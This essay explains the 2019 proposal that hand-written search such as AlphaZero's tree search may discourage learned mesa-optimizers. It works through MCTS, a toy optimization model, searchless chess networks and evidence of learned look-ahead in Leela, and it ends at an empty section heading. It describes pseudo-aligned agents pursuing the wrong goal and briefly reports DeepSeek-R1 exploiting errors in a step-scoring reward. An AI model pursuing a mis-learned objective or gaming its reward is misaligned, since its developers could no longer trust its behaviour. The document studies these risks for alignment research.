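# Hard-coded optimization as a way to discourage learned mesa-optimizers

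## What the 2019 paper proposed

Hard-coded optimization is an optimization procedure that designers write into an AI system by hand, with learned parts supplying some of its inputs. For example, a chess program may use a hand-written algorithm to search through possible moves and a neural network to judge the resulting positions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) suggested that hard-coding search in this way might make training less likely to produce a network that does its own search. If the program around the network already searches well, a second search inside the network would improve performance less. This matters for safety because a search that arises in training pursues a goal that no programmer wrote, and that goal may be the wrong one.

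### Optimizers and their objectives

In the paper's narrow sense, an optimizer is a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs. A network that compares possible routes through a maze and picks the shortest is an optimizer, but one that has memorized the right turn at every junction is not, even if the two behave identically.

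Training is also an optimizer. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts a network's parameters little by little to improve some criterion, such as loss or reward. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network runs a search of its own, they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and the objective of its search the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that did well in the training environment. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

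The paper's toy example is an agent trained to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so on these mazes an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things receive the same reward. If the trained agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might reliably go to the blue door, which would make it robustly aligned in the paper's terms. It might instead reliably go to the red objects. It would then be pseudo-aligned, meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not on other data. The agent might also get lost, but that is less worrying, because an agent that heads for red objects is still good at getting through mazes and uses that skill for the wrong end.

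### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The paper's example of hard-coded optimization is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which is used in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, combined MCTS with a single neural network, where other systems use separate policy and value networks. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a number estimating how the game will end.

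The search grows a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. Each node stands for the position that some sequence of moves leads to. To grow the tree, the program repeats four steps, 800 times for every move it makes during training:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program walks down the tree, choosing a move at each node by a fixed formula, until it arrives at a position it has not yet examined.
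2. Expansion: it adds this position to the tree, using the rules of the game to work out what the board looks like.
3. Evaluation: the network estimates the value of the new position and assigns probabilities to the moves available there. If the game is over, the program uses the real result instead: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
4. Back-up: the program carries this value back along the path to the root, updating the average value of each move on the way and adding one to each move's visit count.

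In a two-player game, the value also has to change sign at every turn on the way up, since what is good for one player is bad for the other. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) includes this detail.

The formula in the selection step picks the move

a* = argmax over a of [ Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)) ]

Here s is the position and a is a candidate move. Q(s,a) is the average value the search has found after playing a in s. P(s,a) is the probability the network assigns to a. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried a from s, and Σ_b N(s,b) is the sum of those counts over every move b available in s. The designers set the constant c, which determines how much weight exploration gets. "Argmax" means the move for which the bracketed expression is largest.

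For example, let c be 1, and suppose the search has tried two moves from a position a total of 16 times. Move A has 12 visits, an average value of 0.5 and a network probability of 0.2. Move B has 4 visits, an average of 0.3 and a probability of 0.6. A scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 4/13, or about 0.56, and B scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 4/5, which is 0.78. So the search tries B next, although A has the higher average. If B's average stays at 0.3, its bonus shrinks with each visit, and the search tries B six times before going back to A. When the simulations run out, the program uses the visit counts at the root to choose a move. In match play, it chooses the move with the most visits.

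AlphaZero's designers wrote the four-step loop, the formula and the constant c. They also supplied the rules of the game, which the search needs to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. Training produced the move probabilities P and the value estimates. Q is partly designed and partly learned, since it is a hand-written average of numbers that mostly come from the network.

The learned parts strongly influence where the search goes. Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the move probabilities control the breadth of the tree and the value estimates control its depth. The network had no such role in selection in older versions of MCTS. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, compare AlphaZero's formula with the standard one, in which the exploration bonus depends only on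 visit counts. The network's influence on selection does weaken as the search goes on. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), largely from DeepMind, proves that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution to a trade-off between choosing moves with high Q and staying close to the network's probabilities. The weight on staying close falls roughly with the square root of the number of simulations. A long search can therefore override a bad move proposal, but bad value estimates are harder to correct because they are used to calculate Q.

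### The two passages on hard-coded optimization

Hubinger and colleagues discuss hard-coded optimization twice, and the two passages make different claims.

Section 2.2 concerns whether mesa-optimizers arise at all. It lists features of a training setup that could favour them, such as large model capacity, a bias towards simple solutions, and memory that lets a network carry intermediate results forward. The list ends with hard-coded optimization as "one possible means of alleviating some of these issues". In this arrangement, the learned part of the system "provides only the objective function", and the designers supply the procedure that searches with it. According to the paper, the stronger the explicit search, the less optimization the network has to do implicitly, so an architecture with MCTS built in "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers". This argument about incentives relies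 on the paper's wider model of where in a system optimization gets done. It doesn't rule out a mesa-optimizer in a system that has explicit search, because some benefit could remain.

In 2019, a reader asked online how hard-coded optimization could help, given that the danger lies in the objective being wrong. The reply was that the argument concerns only whether mesa-optimization happens, not how well aligned any resulting mesa-optimizer would be.

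According to Section 3.3, hard-coded optimization "may be used to prevent some of the sources of pseudo-alignment", because it may let designers specify the objective directly or train it directly. The paper's example combines a model that learns to predict the base objective with a powerful hand-written optimizer that searches for whatever the model scores highly. Part of the benefit is that designers know which component holds the goal and can train it with its own signal, whereas nobody knows which weights hold the goal in a network that has learned to search.

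"Risks from Learned Optimization" also gives a more specific reason to hard-code optimization. Ordinary training selects a mesa-optimizer for its behaviour, so a wrong objective persists as long as it leads to good actions. Training a reward predictor instead selects for accurate predictions, "even if a bad prediction would result in a good policy". The paper adds that a learned model of the base objective is still underdetermined off-distribution (on inputs unlike those seen in training), so the method does not guarantee robust alignment.

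The heavy hedging in both passages ("might", "may", "some of") is appropriate, because the paper reports no experiment on either claim. The authors acknowledge that section 2 deliberately offers theoretical considerations instead of concrete examples. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so inducing it then would have required an artificial setup. They also doubted that anyone could check the result, because researchers could see little inside neural networks and had no precise general definition of "optimizer". This second problem also makes the proposal hard to test, since showing that explicit search discourages learned search requires a way to tell whether a network is searching.

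### What counts as hard-coded optimization

Many systems combine hand-written search with learned parts, and they divide the work between the two differently. The reward predictor with a planner, from section 3.3, divides it most cleanly. In the maze, a network would learn from experience which outcomes earn reward, and an ordinary path-finding routine would search for a route to the outcome with the highest predicted reward.

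AlphaZero divides the work differently, as described above, and its successor MuZero leaves even more of it to training. MuZero keeps the tree search but, as Murphy describes it, is no longer given the rules. It learns a model that predicts the result and reward of an action, and it searches using that model.

Hubinger and colleagues point to two further systems with built-in optimization. One is TreeQN, which Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues built for Atari games and a box-pushing task (*TreeQN and ATreeC*, 2017). TreeQN encodes the current state as a vector, then uses a learned transition function to predict the state that follows each possible action, repeating this to a fixed depth. Other learned functions estimate the reward at each step and the value of each predicted state, and a hand-written backup procedure combines these estimates into a score for each currently available action.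 Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can train all the learned parts together.

The other system is the Universal Planning Network, from *Universal Planning Networks* (Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues, 2018). It plans by gradient descent rather than tree search. It receives an image of the current scene and an image of the goal, and starts from a random sequence of actions. A learned model predicts where those actions would lead, and the planner measures how far the predicted end state is from the goal in a learned space of representations. It then adjusts the actions to reduce that distance, and repeats. This gradient descent on the actions is the hand-written optimizer, while an outer round of gradient descent trains the representations so that the resulting actions match an expert's.

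The network at the far end of the range has no hard-coded search. Hubinger and colleagues cite research in which recurrent networks, which pass information from one time step to the next, learned optimization algorithms. They infer that a sufficiently expressive model could learn everything in a Universal Planning Network, including the planning steps, which would make it a mesa-optimizer.

| System | Search procedure | Model of what actions lead to | What the search scores by |
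|---|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor with planner | Hand-written | Hand-written or learned | Learned prediction of reward |
| AlphaZero | Hand-written, guided by learned move probabilities | Hand-written rules | Rules at the end of a game, learned values before it |
| MuZero | Hand-written, guided by learned move probabilities | Learned | Learned rewards and values |
| TreeQN | Hand-written | Learned | Learned rewards and values |
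| Universal Planning Networks | Hand-written | Learned | Distance to the goal in a learned space |
| Recurrent network that learns to search | Learned | Learned | Learned |

Section 2.2 describes a learned part that provides only the objective function. Only the reward predictor clearly fits that description, and only if designers also supply the model of what actions lead to. AlphaZero, the best-known system with built-in MCTS, does not fit, because its ultimate objective comes from the rules of the game and its network also proposes moves, which is part of the searching. The network's contribution to the search is substantial. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine at the time, and did not lose a game to it in a match of 100. Silver and colleagues credit the network with focusing the search on the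 most promising lines. The network's value estimates could be called an objective, since most simulations stop long before the game ends and the search goes by those estimates, but the network would still be providing move probabilities as well.

TreeQN and Universal Planning Networks raise a different problem for section 3.3, whose argument requires a component that training selects for accurate prediction. In a Universal Planning Network, the outer training signal is whether the actions match the expert's, so a distorted measure of distance is good enough if it produces the right actions. TreeQN in its basic form has a similar weakness. Its hand-written tree guarantees less than it appears to, because it fixes the shape of the search while training determines what the nodes represent. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the transition model is only weakly tied to the real environment.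 They tried extra training objectives to strengthen that tie, but still consider reliably interpretable plans an open problem.

In the same 2019 discussion, one of the paper's authors remarked that systems with hard-coded optimization "aren't mesa-optimizers", because the term is for models that learned to optimize. The paper uses the term more loosely, and section 3.3 applies "mesa-optimizer" and "mesa-objective" to the system whose optimizer is hand-written. On the stricter usage, part of the proposal is true by definition. Suppose two maze agents both search for routes to red things and walk to them. Gradient descent produced the first agent's search. An engineer wrote the second agent's search, and training produced only a predictor that assigns reward to red things instead of doors. On the stricter usage, only the first agent is a pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizer.

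AlphaZero as a whole is not a mesa-optimizer, but that definition does not settle whether the network inside it is one. The network is a learned model, so if it also searches in its own computation, it is a mesa-optimizer, whatever program surrounds it. Section 2.2 amounts to a prediction that training will produce networks that search less often, or with weaker search in them, when the system already has a strong explicit search.

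## Why built-in search might leave less need for learned search

The prediction in section 2.2 holds only if three conditions are met. Some tasks must reward optimizing at run time for the particular case, built-in search must be able to do that optimizing, and learned search must then add little to the score that training selects for. Hubinger and colleagues argue at length that run-time optimization can help, but say much less about the other two conditions.

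### Why optimizing at run time can pay

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Narrowing a set of candidate policies to half its size takes one bit, and narrowing it to an eighth takes three. Finding a policy that reliably performs well takes some minimum number of bits. Training can apply these bits by tuning the network, or the trained network can apply them at run time by choosing its action.

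Their toy model of this choice supposes that an environment contains N different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It can use some of them to produce a network that applies x bits of its own optimization whenever it runs, and f(x) is the price of such a network. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, which training has to spread over all N instances. The network doesn't have to spread its x bits, because it applies all of them to whichever instance it faces. The model assumes that training picks the x that gives each instance the most bits in total:

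x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], subject to P − f(x) ≥ 0

For example, let P = 1000, N = 100 and f(x) = 5x². A network that does no search gets 10 bits per instance, all from tuning. Producing a network with 10 bits of search uses 500 of P, which leaves 5 bits of tuning per instance. The total of 15 bits is the maximum, so x* = 10. If N is only 10, the same optimization power provides ten times as much tuning per instance, and x* falls to 1. Optimizing at run time is therefore more useful in more varied environments.

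"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, including that f barely depends on the environment. A commenter objected in 2019 that a practical search needs knowledge of its domain, and a co-author agreed that f could not be fully independent of the environment. The model also assumes that instances share nothing, which seems to me the weaker assumption in a game like chess, where one lesson about king safety helps in millions of positions.

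The compression argument supports a similar conclusion, because training tends to favour simple solutions and a search routine can be much shorter to describe than the policy it produces. Directions through one long maze need an entry for every turn, while a general path-finding routine stays the same length however long the maze is. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze-solver even from training on a single maze.

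The 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that ordinary training doesn't favor search. Human programmers write short programs because their own time is scarcer than computer time. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network with a fixed number of serial steps and a fixed amount of memory, so any steps or memory used to compare candidates are unavailable for better heuristics. The essay makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Commenters answered that a network could learn heuristics that reduce the computation its search needs, and that good problem-solvers rarely enumerate options. Part of the dispute is over the word "search", which the essay reserves for processes that evaluate many candidates before returning the best.

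### How far heuristics go without search

Hubinger and colleagues gave chess, Go and shogi as examples of games in which tuning alone does not scale. A DQN agent learns a value for each action and takes the action with the highest value. If such an agent could learn to play chess well, they wrote, it would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally.

In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter disagreed and expected that a very large bundle of learned heuristics would play chess well, given enough capacity and training. The commenter thought heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, though adding a small hand-written search would still improve the result. A co-author replied that it was a matter of degree, since heuristics do fairly well and more optimization keeps helping. The co-author put AlphaZero without its tree search at about International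 Master level, which is strong but not superhuman, and suspected that its network already did some search.

Another participant offered a game as a counterexample. Two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string, and after each turn the program replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled output with no known pattern. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit is 1. Heuristics don't help here, so a player has to compute where the moves lead. A fixed starting string allows only 1,024 possible games, which a player could memorize, but randomizing the string prevents this. The first commenter accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of "realistic".

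Chess and Go are more realistic than the hash game, and researchers have measured how well networks play them without explicit search. They use Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of the time. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a rating of 3,055 for the network of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, when it played its most probable move. The AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion was rated slightly higher, at 3,144. With tree search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

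In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves in positions from 10 million human games. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, scored every legal move and played the one with the highest score. Against humans on the website Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2895, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level.

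That figure needs some discounting, because the same network rated only 2299 against other programs and had a little help from Stockfish in won positions. It needed that help because, with several winning moves available, it could switch between plans without finishing the game. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think the label "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence for networks of this kind, which nobody has tested at classical time controls.

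Searchless play has since improved. The network trained in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) is rated 2374, compared with 2299 for the 270-million-parameter network on the same scale, and uses less than a fiftieth as much computation per move. Its rating rises to 2466 if it evaluates the position after each legal move.

Explicit search still makes a large difference to any given network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measures one model across a wide range of search budgets, and *CHSM8* (2026) includes ratings for ChessLFM, another recent chess model, with and without search.

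| System | Game | Network alone | With explicit search | Amount of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
| Model in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | Chess | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 searches per move |
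| ChessLFM | Chess | 1,687 | 2,001 | About 0.76 seconds per move |

The gains within each row are meaningful, but the ratings come from different pools of players, so only the AlphaZero and Leela rows can be compared with each other. The strongest engines all search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela.

A better network can nevertheless make up for a modest amount of search. Two of the models in *CHSM8* choose each move in a single pass and are still about 50 to 70 points ahead of ChessLFM with search, which takes about 30 times as long per move.

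Most of these searchless players also owe their skill to earlier search. Miłosz and colleagues point out that developers usually train them to imitate a stronger, slower teacher. Labelling the data for the 270-million-parameter network took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish computation. Such networks show that heuristics can capture much of what a search finds, but they don't show that training could have found it without search.

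In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Go program, QZero, using a relative of the DQN method, with no tree search in training or play. After five months on seven GPUs, it settled at 5 dan on an online platform. They estimate this at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo, compared with 3,600 to 3,800 for top professionals. So a DQN-like agent can become a strong amateur at Go without built-in tree search, but we can't tell from its rating whether it searches internally.

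### Where designers can supply the search

In board games, designers can write down exactly what each move leads to. The case for explicit search as a general safety measure depends on how widely it can be used outside board games.

An alignment researcher who later surveyed built-in optimizers online hoped they could partly address the worry about mesa-optimizers. If run-time optimization makes systems more competitive, developers should be adding it on purpose, and in 2019 some people took the apparent lack of such systems as evidence against the worry. A trend towards built-in optimizers would make the worry more credible, but it would also help address it, because engineers can understand and control an optimizer they wrote. The researcher called this "transparency via architecture". It would only work if building in the optimizer didn't reduce performance, since training would otherwise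 still favor learned optimizers. Even then, the researcher saw it as one safety mechanism among several and did not expect it to rule out learned search.

*Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Amos, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) made it easier to place a solver inside a neural network. The network outputs the numbers that define an optimization problem, and the solver finds the solution. The software then calculates how the solution would change if those numbers changed, so gradient descent can train the network through the solver. The method covers convex problems, in which any solution that small changes can't improve is also the best overall.

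∂-Explainer, one of the systems in the survey, puts an optimizer on top of a 110-million-parameter version of the language model BERT for natural-language inference. It did noticeably better than that model alone and marginally better than a BERT three times the size. Gnu-RL, another system in the survey, controls heating and cooling in buildings. It learns how a building behaves by imitating expert control, and a built-in optimizer picks the settings. The optimizer improved performance in at least ∂-Explainer, so the survey's condition can be met. But people first had to put each task into a form that a solver accepts, which is far harder for open-ended work.

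Tree search is harder to apply to language models than to games like chess. It requires a way to determine what each step leads to and how promising the result is. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, while a language model chooses each word fragment from a vocabulary of many thousands, and there are no fixed rules for scoring a half-finished argument.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, lists Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers also had no success with a model that scored individual reasoning steps, the kind of evaluation a search would need. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct, and training led the reasoning model to exploit errors in the scores. They caution that these failures do not prove that the methods can't work.

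The developers of DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with reinforcement learning that left the reasoning to the model. In training, the model learned to check its work, backtrack and try alternatives in its written reasoning. It solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, at the first attempt. Taking a majority vote over many attempts, a simple hand-written procedure, raised this to 86.7%. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, voting over 64 attempts raised the score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting is a crude stand-in for search, but here most of the performance came from the learned procedure and the hand-written one added to it, whereas the 2019 proposal needs the reverse. The learned procedure does at least run in text that people can read.

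Developers still use explicit search with language models. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) trains models to plan in their own text and to take part in an external search. Its model tracks the board reliably and makes legal moves, so it can partly replace a simulator. *DeepSearch* (2025) adds MCTS to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Both use search where states or outcomes are clear, which is close to the conditions that made it work in chess.

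### What explicit search changes in the toy model

Even where designers can supply a good search, it does not follow that training will produce less learned search. The 2019 model has no term for explicit search, but it is easy to extend. Suppose explicit search contributes h bits to every instance. Each instance then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x + h

Because h does not depend on x, adding it raises the whole curve without moving its maximum. In the earlier example, three bits of explicit search raise the total from 15 to 18, but x* remains 10. The incentive for training to produce a network that searches is therefore unchanged.

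The paper's conclusion therefore needs a further assumption. One candidate is that performance only has to be good enough. If 12 bits per instance suffice, a system without explicit search needs about 2.25 bits of learned search, since 10 − 0.05x² + x first reaches 12 there. With h = 3, tuning and explicit search already provide 13 bits, so no learned search is necessary. This assumption may suit a product with a fixed specification, but it fits self-play badly because the opponent keeps improving too.

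A separate penalty on learned search, such as one on the network's computation, is not enough by itself for explicit search to reduce learned search. If every bit of learned search lowers the score by half a bit, x* drops from 10 to 5 with or without explicit search. Explicit search makes a difference only if extra bits are worth less as the total grows. It can then provide the most valuable gains, and those that remain may be too small to outweigh the penalty on learned search.

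The case where the built-in and learned searches overlap is closest to the paper's own reasoning, that explicit search reduces the need for any other optimization. Suppose the two find the same things, so only the stronger one counts. With h = 3 and no learned search, the total is 13 bits, still below the 15 that a network with 10 bits of learned search would get. The network without learned search gets the higher total only once h exceeds 5.

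Weaker explicit search could still help by making learned search harder to reach. With h = 3, a network would need about 3.7 bits of learned search before it did better than a network with none. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so training might never get to that amount.

In practice, built-in and learned search probably overlap only partly. Explicit search in AlphaZero and Leela relies on the network's evaluations of positions, so a network that looks further ahead also improves the search. When Monroe and colleagues put their stronger network into Leela, the full engine gained over 100 Elo with tree search running. They did not establish whether the network's advantage came from look-ahead or better pattern recognition, but improving the network still strengthened an engine that already had explicit search. Adding more explicit search brings diminishing returns. In *Engineering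 Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

AlphaGo Zero's training method raises a more basic difficulty, because it does not score the network on how well the whole program plays. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, the network's loss is

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move a, p(a) is the probability that the network gives the move before the tree search, and π(a) is the probability that the search gives it after its simulations. Training lowers the loss by making the network predict what the search will conclude. The explicit search supplies the target but does none of the predicting, so it doesn't make search inside the network redundant. A network that could look ahead for itself would have a way to match the target more often. The reward predictor in section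 3.3 isn't under this pressure, because it learns from observed rewards and never has to predict the planner's choices.

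## Do networks trained with explicit search still learn to look ahead?

In an online exchange, an alignment researcher applied the incentive argument to AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaGo Zero. The researcher suspected, without proof, that AlphaGo's network contains no planner of its own, because the program already has a hand-written one and there seemed to be no reason for training to produce another. The researcher also doubted that a ResNet (the type of network in AlphaGo Zero, though not in the original AlphaGo) could do anything so complicated. But the researcher conceded that a network that learns to predict the outcome of search-guided games is more likely to do some searching itself.

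### Search as a training target

That concession applies to AlphaZero's network, which learns to predict the results of search-guided games and the search's visit counts. The −Σ π(a) log p(a) term in its loss trains it to predict the visit counts.

Suppose a position contains a winning knight sacrifice. The network gives it a probability of only 5%, since giving up a knight usually loses. The tree search tries it a few times, gets good values, and ends up spending 80% of its visits there. If we lump all the other moves together, this term of the loss is −0.8 ln 0.05 − 0.2 ln 0.95, or about 2.41. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.50 if the network gave the sacrifice 80%. Gradient descent raises the sacrifice's score in proportion to the gap between 0.80 and 0.05, which is large here. If the search had also given the sacrifice 5% of its visits, the score would get no push at all. *Engineering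 Efficient Self-Play Chess* makes the same point about searches that use little compute, which may produce many positions but give the network little information about which moves to prefer.

The loss does not specify how the network should get to 80%. The network could learn a pattern, such as an enemy king in the corner with a rook ready to attack along the edge, or it could work out what happens after the sacrifice. In a nearly identical position where a defender covers the mating square, the search might give the sacrifice 2% of its visits. A network that checks the follow-up can get both positions right, while one that relies on the pattern has to learn another exception.

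A model can also learn the results of a search without being able to search. In a self-play example from *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a slow system runs a minimax search, which assumes that each player picks the move that is best for them. A linear model evaluates the positions at the end of each line of play, and training adjusts it to reproduce the result of the search. A linear model only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot search, however closely its output matches the search result.

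Finding out whether a larger network trained this way looks ahead therefore requires examining one. Most of the relevant work is on Leela Chess Zero.

### Evidence of look-ahead in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network with the tree search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. At every layer it has a separate set of activations (internal numbers) for each of the board's 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between squares. The network was trained on the search results of an earlier Leela model, so its training targets came from explicit search, even though the network did not generate the games itself.

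To find positions where look-ahead was likely to matter, the researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. A "move" here is one player's turn, so the third move is the solver's second. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, then every puzzle that the full network got wrong. About 22,500 remained, and sacrifices were heavily overrepresented among them. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original set.

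Their main method was activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. If Leela then gave the correct move a much lower probability, that square's original activations held information the network needed to choose the move.

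The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect of only 0.55.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Removing this one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads carry information along the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. If the third move was a rook move, for instance, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook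 would land. This kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer lines, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to use these heads to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a simple model that reads information out of a network's activations. It predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialized copy of Leela. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear best line.

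Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have a precise account of how the look-ahead works and that they tested only one line of play per puzzle. They also note that their positions were unusually tactical, and that chess itself may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested the same network for look-ahead over longer sequences of moves. In most types of five-move puzzle, the landing square of the fifth move also affected the network's choice. A probe could predict the seventh move with low accuracy, though still better than on a random network.

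The head in layer 12 was also involved at these longer distances. It responds most when a piece moves to a square, the opponent moves to the same square, and the next move goes somewhere else, whether this sequence starts at the first move or later in the line. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism rather than memorizing every combination separately. The mechanism isn't very general, though, since the head matters much less when the opponent replies on a different square.

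Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each with its own follow-up. Disrupting the square of one move's follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the other first move. Comparing alternatives is part of what distinguishes search from look-ahead, so this result goes beyond the 2024 study. Cruz still could not determine whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

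A newer Leela network also handles candidate moves largely separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated the network's layers with thousands of more interpretable features and measured which of them influenced each move. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlapped by only about 7% on average. They call this "parallel reasoning". Some of this separation probably comes from the architecture, since Leela computes each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends.

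One of their case studies recovers the look-ahead found in 2024. Another shows how far the network can be from a systematic search. White can checkmate immediately with a queen move, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers suppressed a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. A procedure that tried the queen move and checked whether the king could escape would have found the mate with or without that pawn.

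### When look-ahead does not decide the move

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that this kind of failure is common. They worked out which move the 2024 study's network would choose if its computation ended after each layer. In many puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer gives the winning move, but the final output is a different move. They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and still found look-ahead. Future squares had large effects, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

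The override seems to come from a learned preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the late layers. When the researchers adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This preference is presumably useful in most games but harmful in positions that call for a sacrifice.

The training target would favour the correct move in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on them, that move received 93.1% of visits on average. Such positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, the loss would have penalized the network's answer. So training a network to match a search can teach it to look ahead without making it a reliable substitute for the search.

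The failure is more surprising because, in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. An explicit search one move deep, using these same estimates, would nearly always have preferred the correct move of the two. The policy network does not reliably make even this comparison internally. The full engine solves the forgotten puzzles with enough simulations, so here the explicit search performs computation that the network has not learned to do itself.

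### Look-ahead, pattern recognition or optimization

A critic of the 2024 study argued online that its evidence fits a network that has only learned to recognize multi-move patterns. To test this, the critic collected composed chess problems, which tend to look unlike ordinary games, and kept 1,895 with only one winning move. Leela's network found the right first move in slightly more than half of them. If it were calculating, longer checkmates should have been harder for it, but it solved them more often than short ones. Its estimated chance of winning was also low for a forced win, averaging about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it didn't.

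One of the researchers behind the 2024 study replied that these problems may be too hard, so Leela may have guessed many of the correct first moves because they looked natural. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by removing puzzles that a weaker network could solve. But the researcher thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. The critic accepted that the results were compatible with occasional look-ahead.

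The two sides disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. The patching experiments provide strong evidence that Leela represents some future moves and uses them to choose its current one. They provide much less evidence about how well this would carry over to unfamiliar positions, and a sufficiently elaborate pattern detector would also need information from the square of a future move.

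Either way, this falls short of mesa-optimization, which requires a search guided by an internal objective. In a post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but did not expect to find a compact representation of the goal of winning. Leela could compare lines using chess-specific heuristics without representing that goal anywhere. Jenner also thought it unlikely that the network has a general search procedure that someone could redirect to a different goal.

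So the prediction about AlphaGo looks too strong if "planner" includes look-ahead, at least for networks that learn from search results. If "planner" means a full optimizer, nothing found in Leela refutes the prediction. The researcher's doubt about ResNets is also unresolved, because the main studies of Leela examined transformers, whose attention heads are central to the look-ahead found there.

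### The missing comparison

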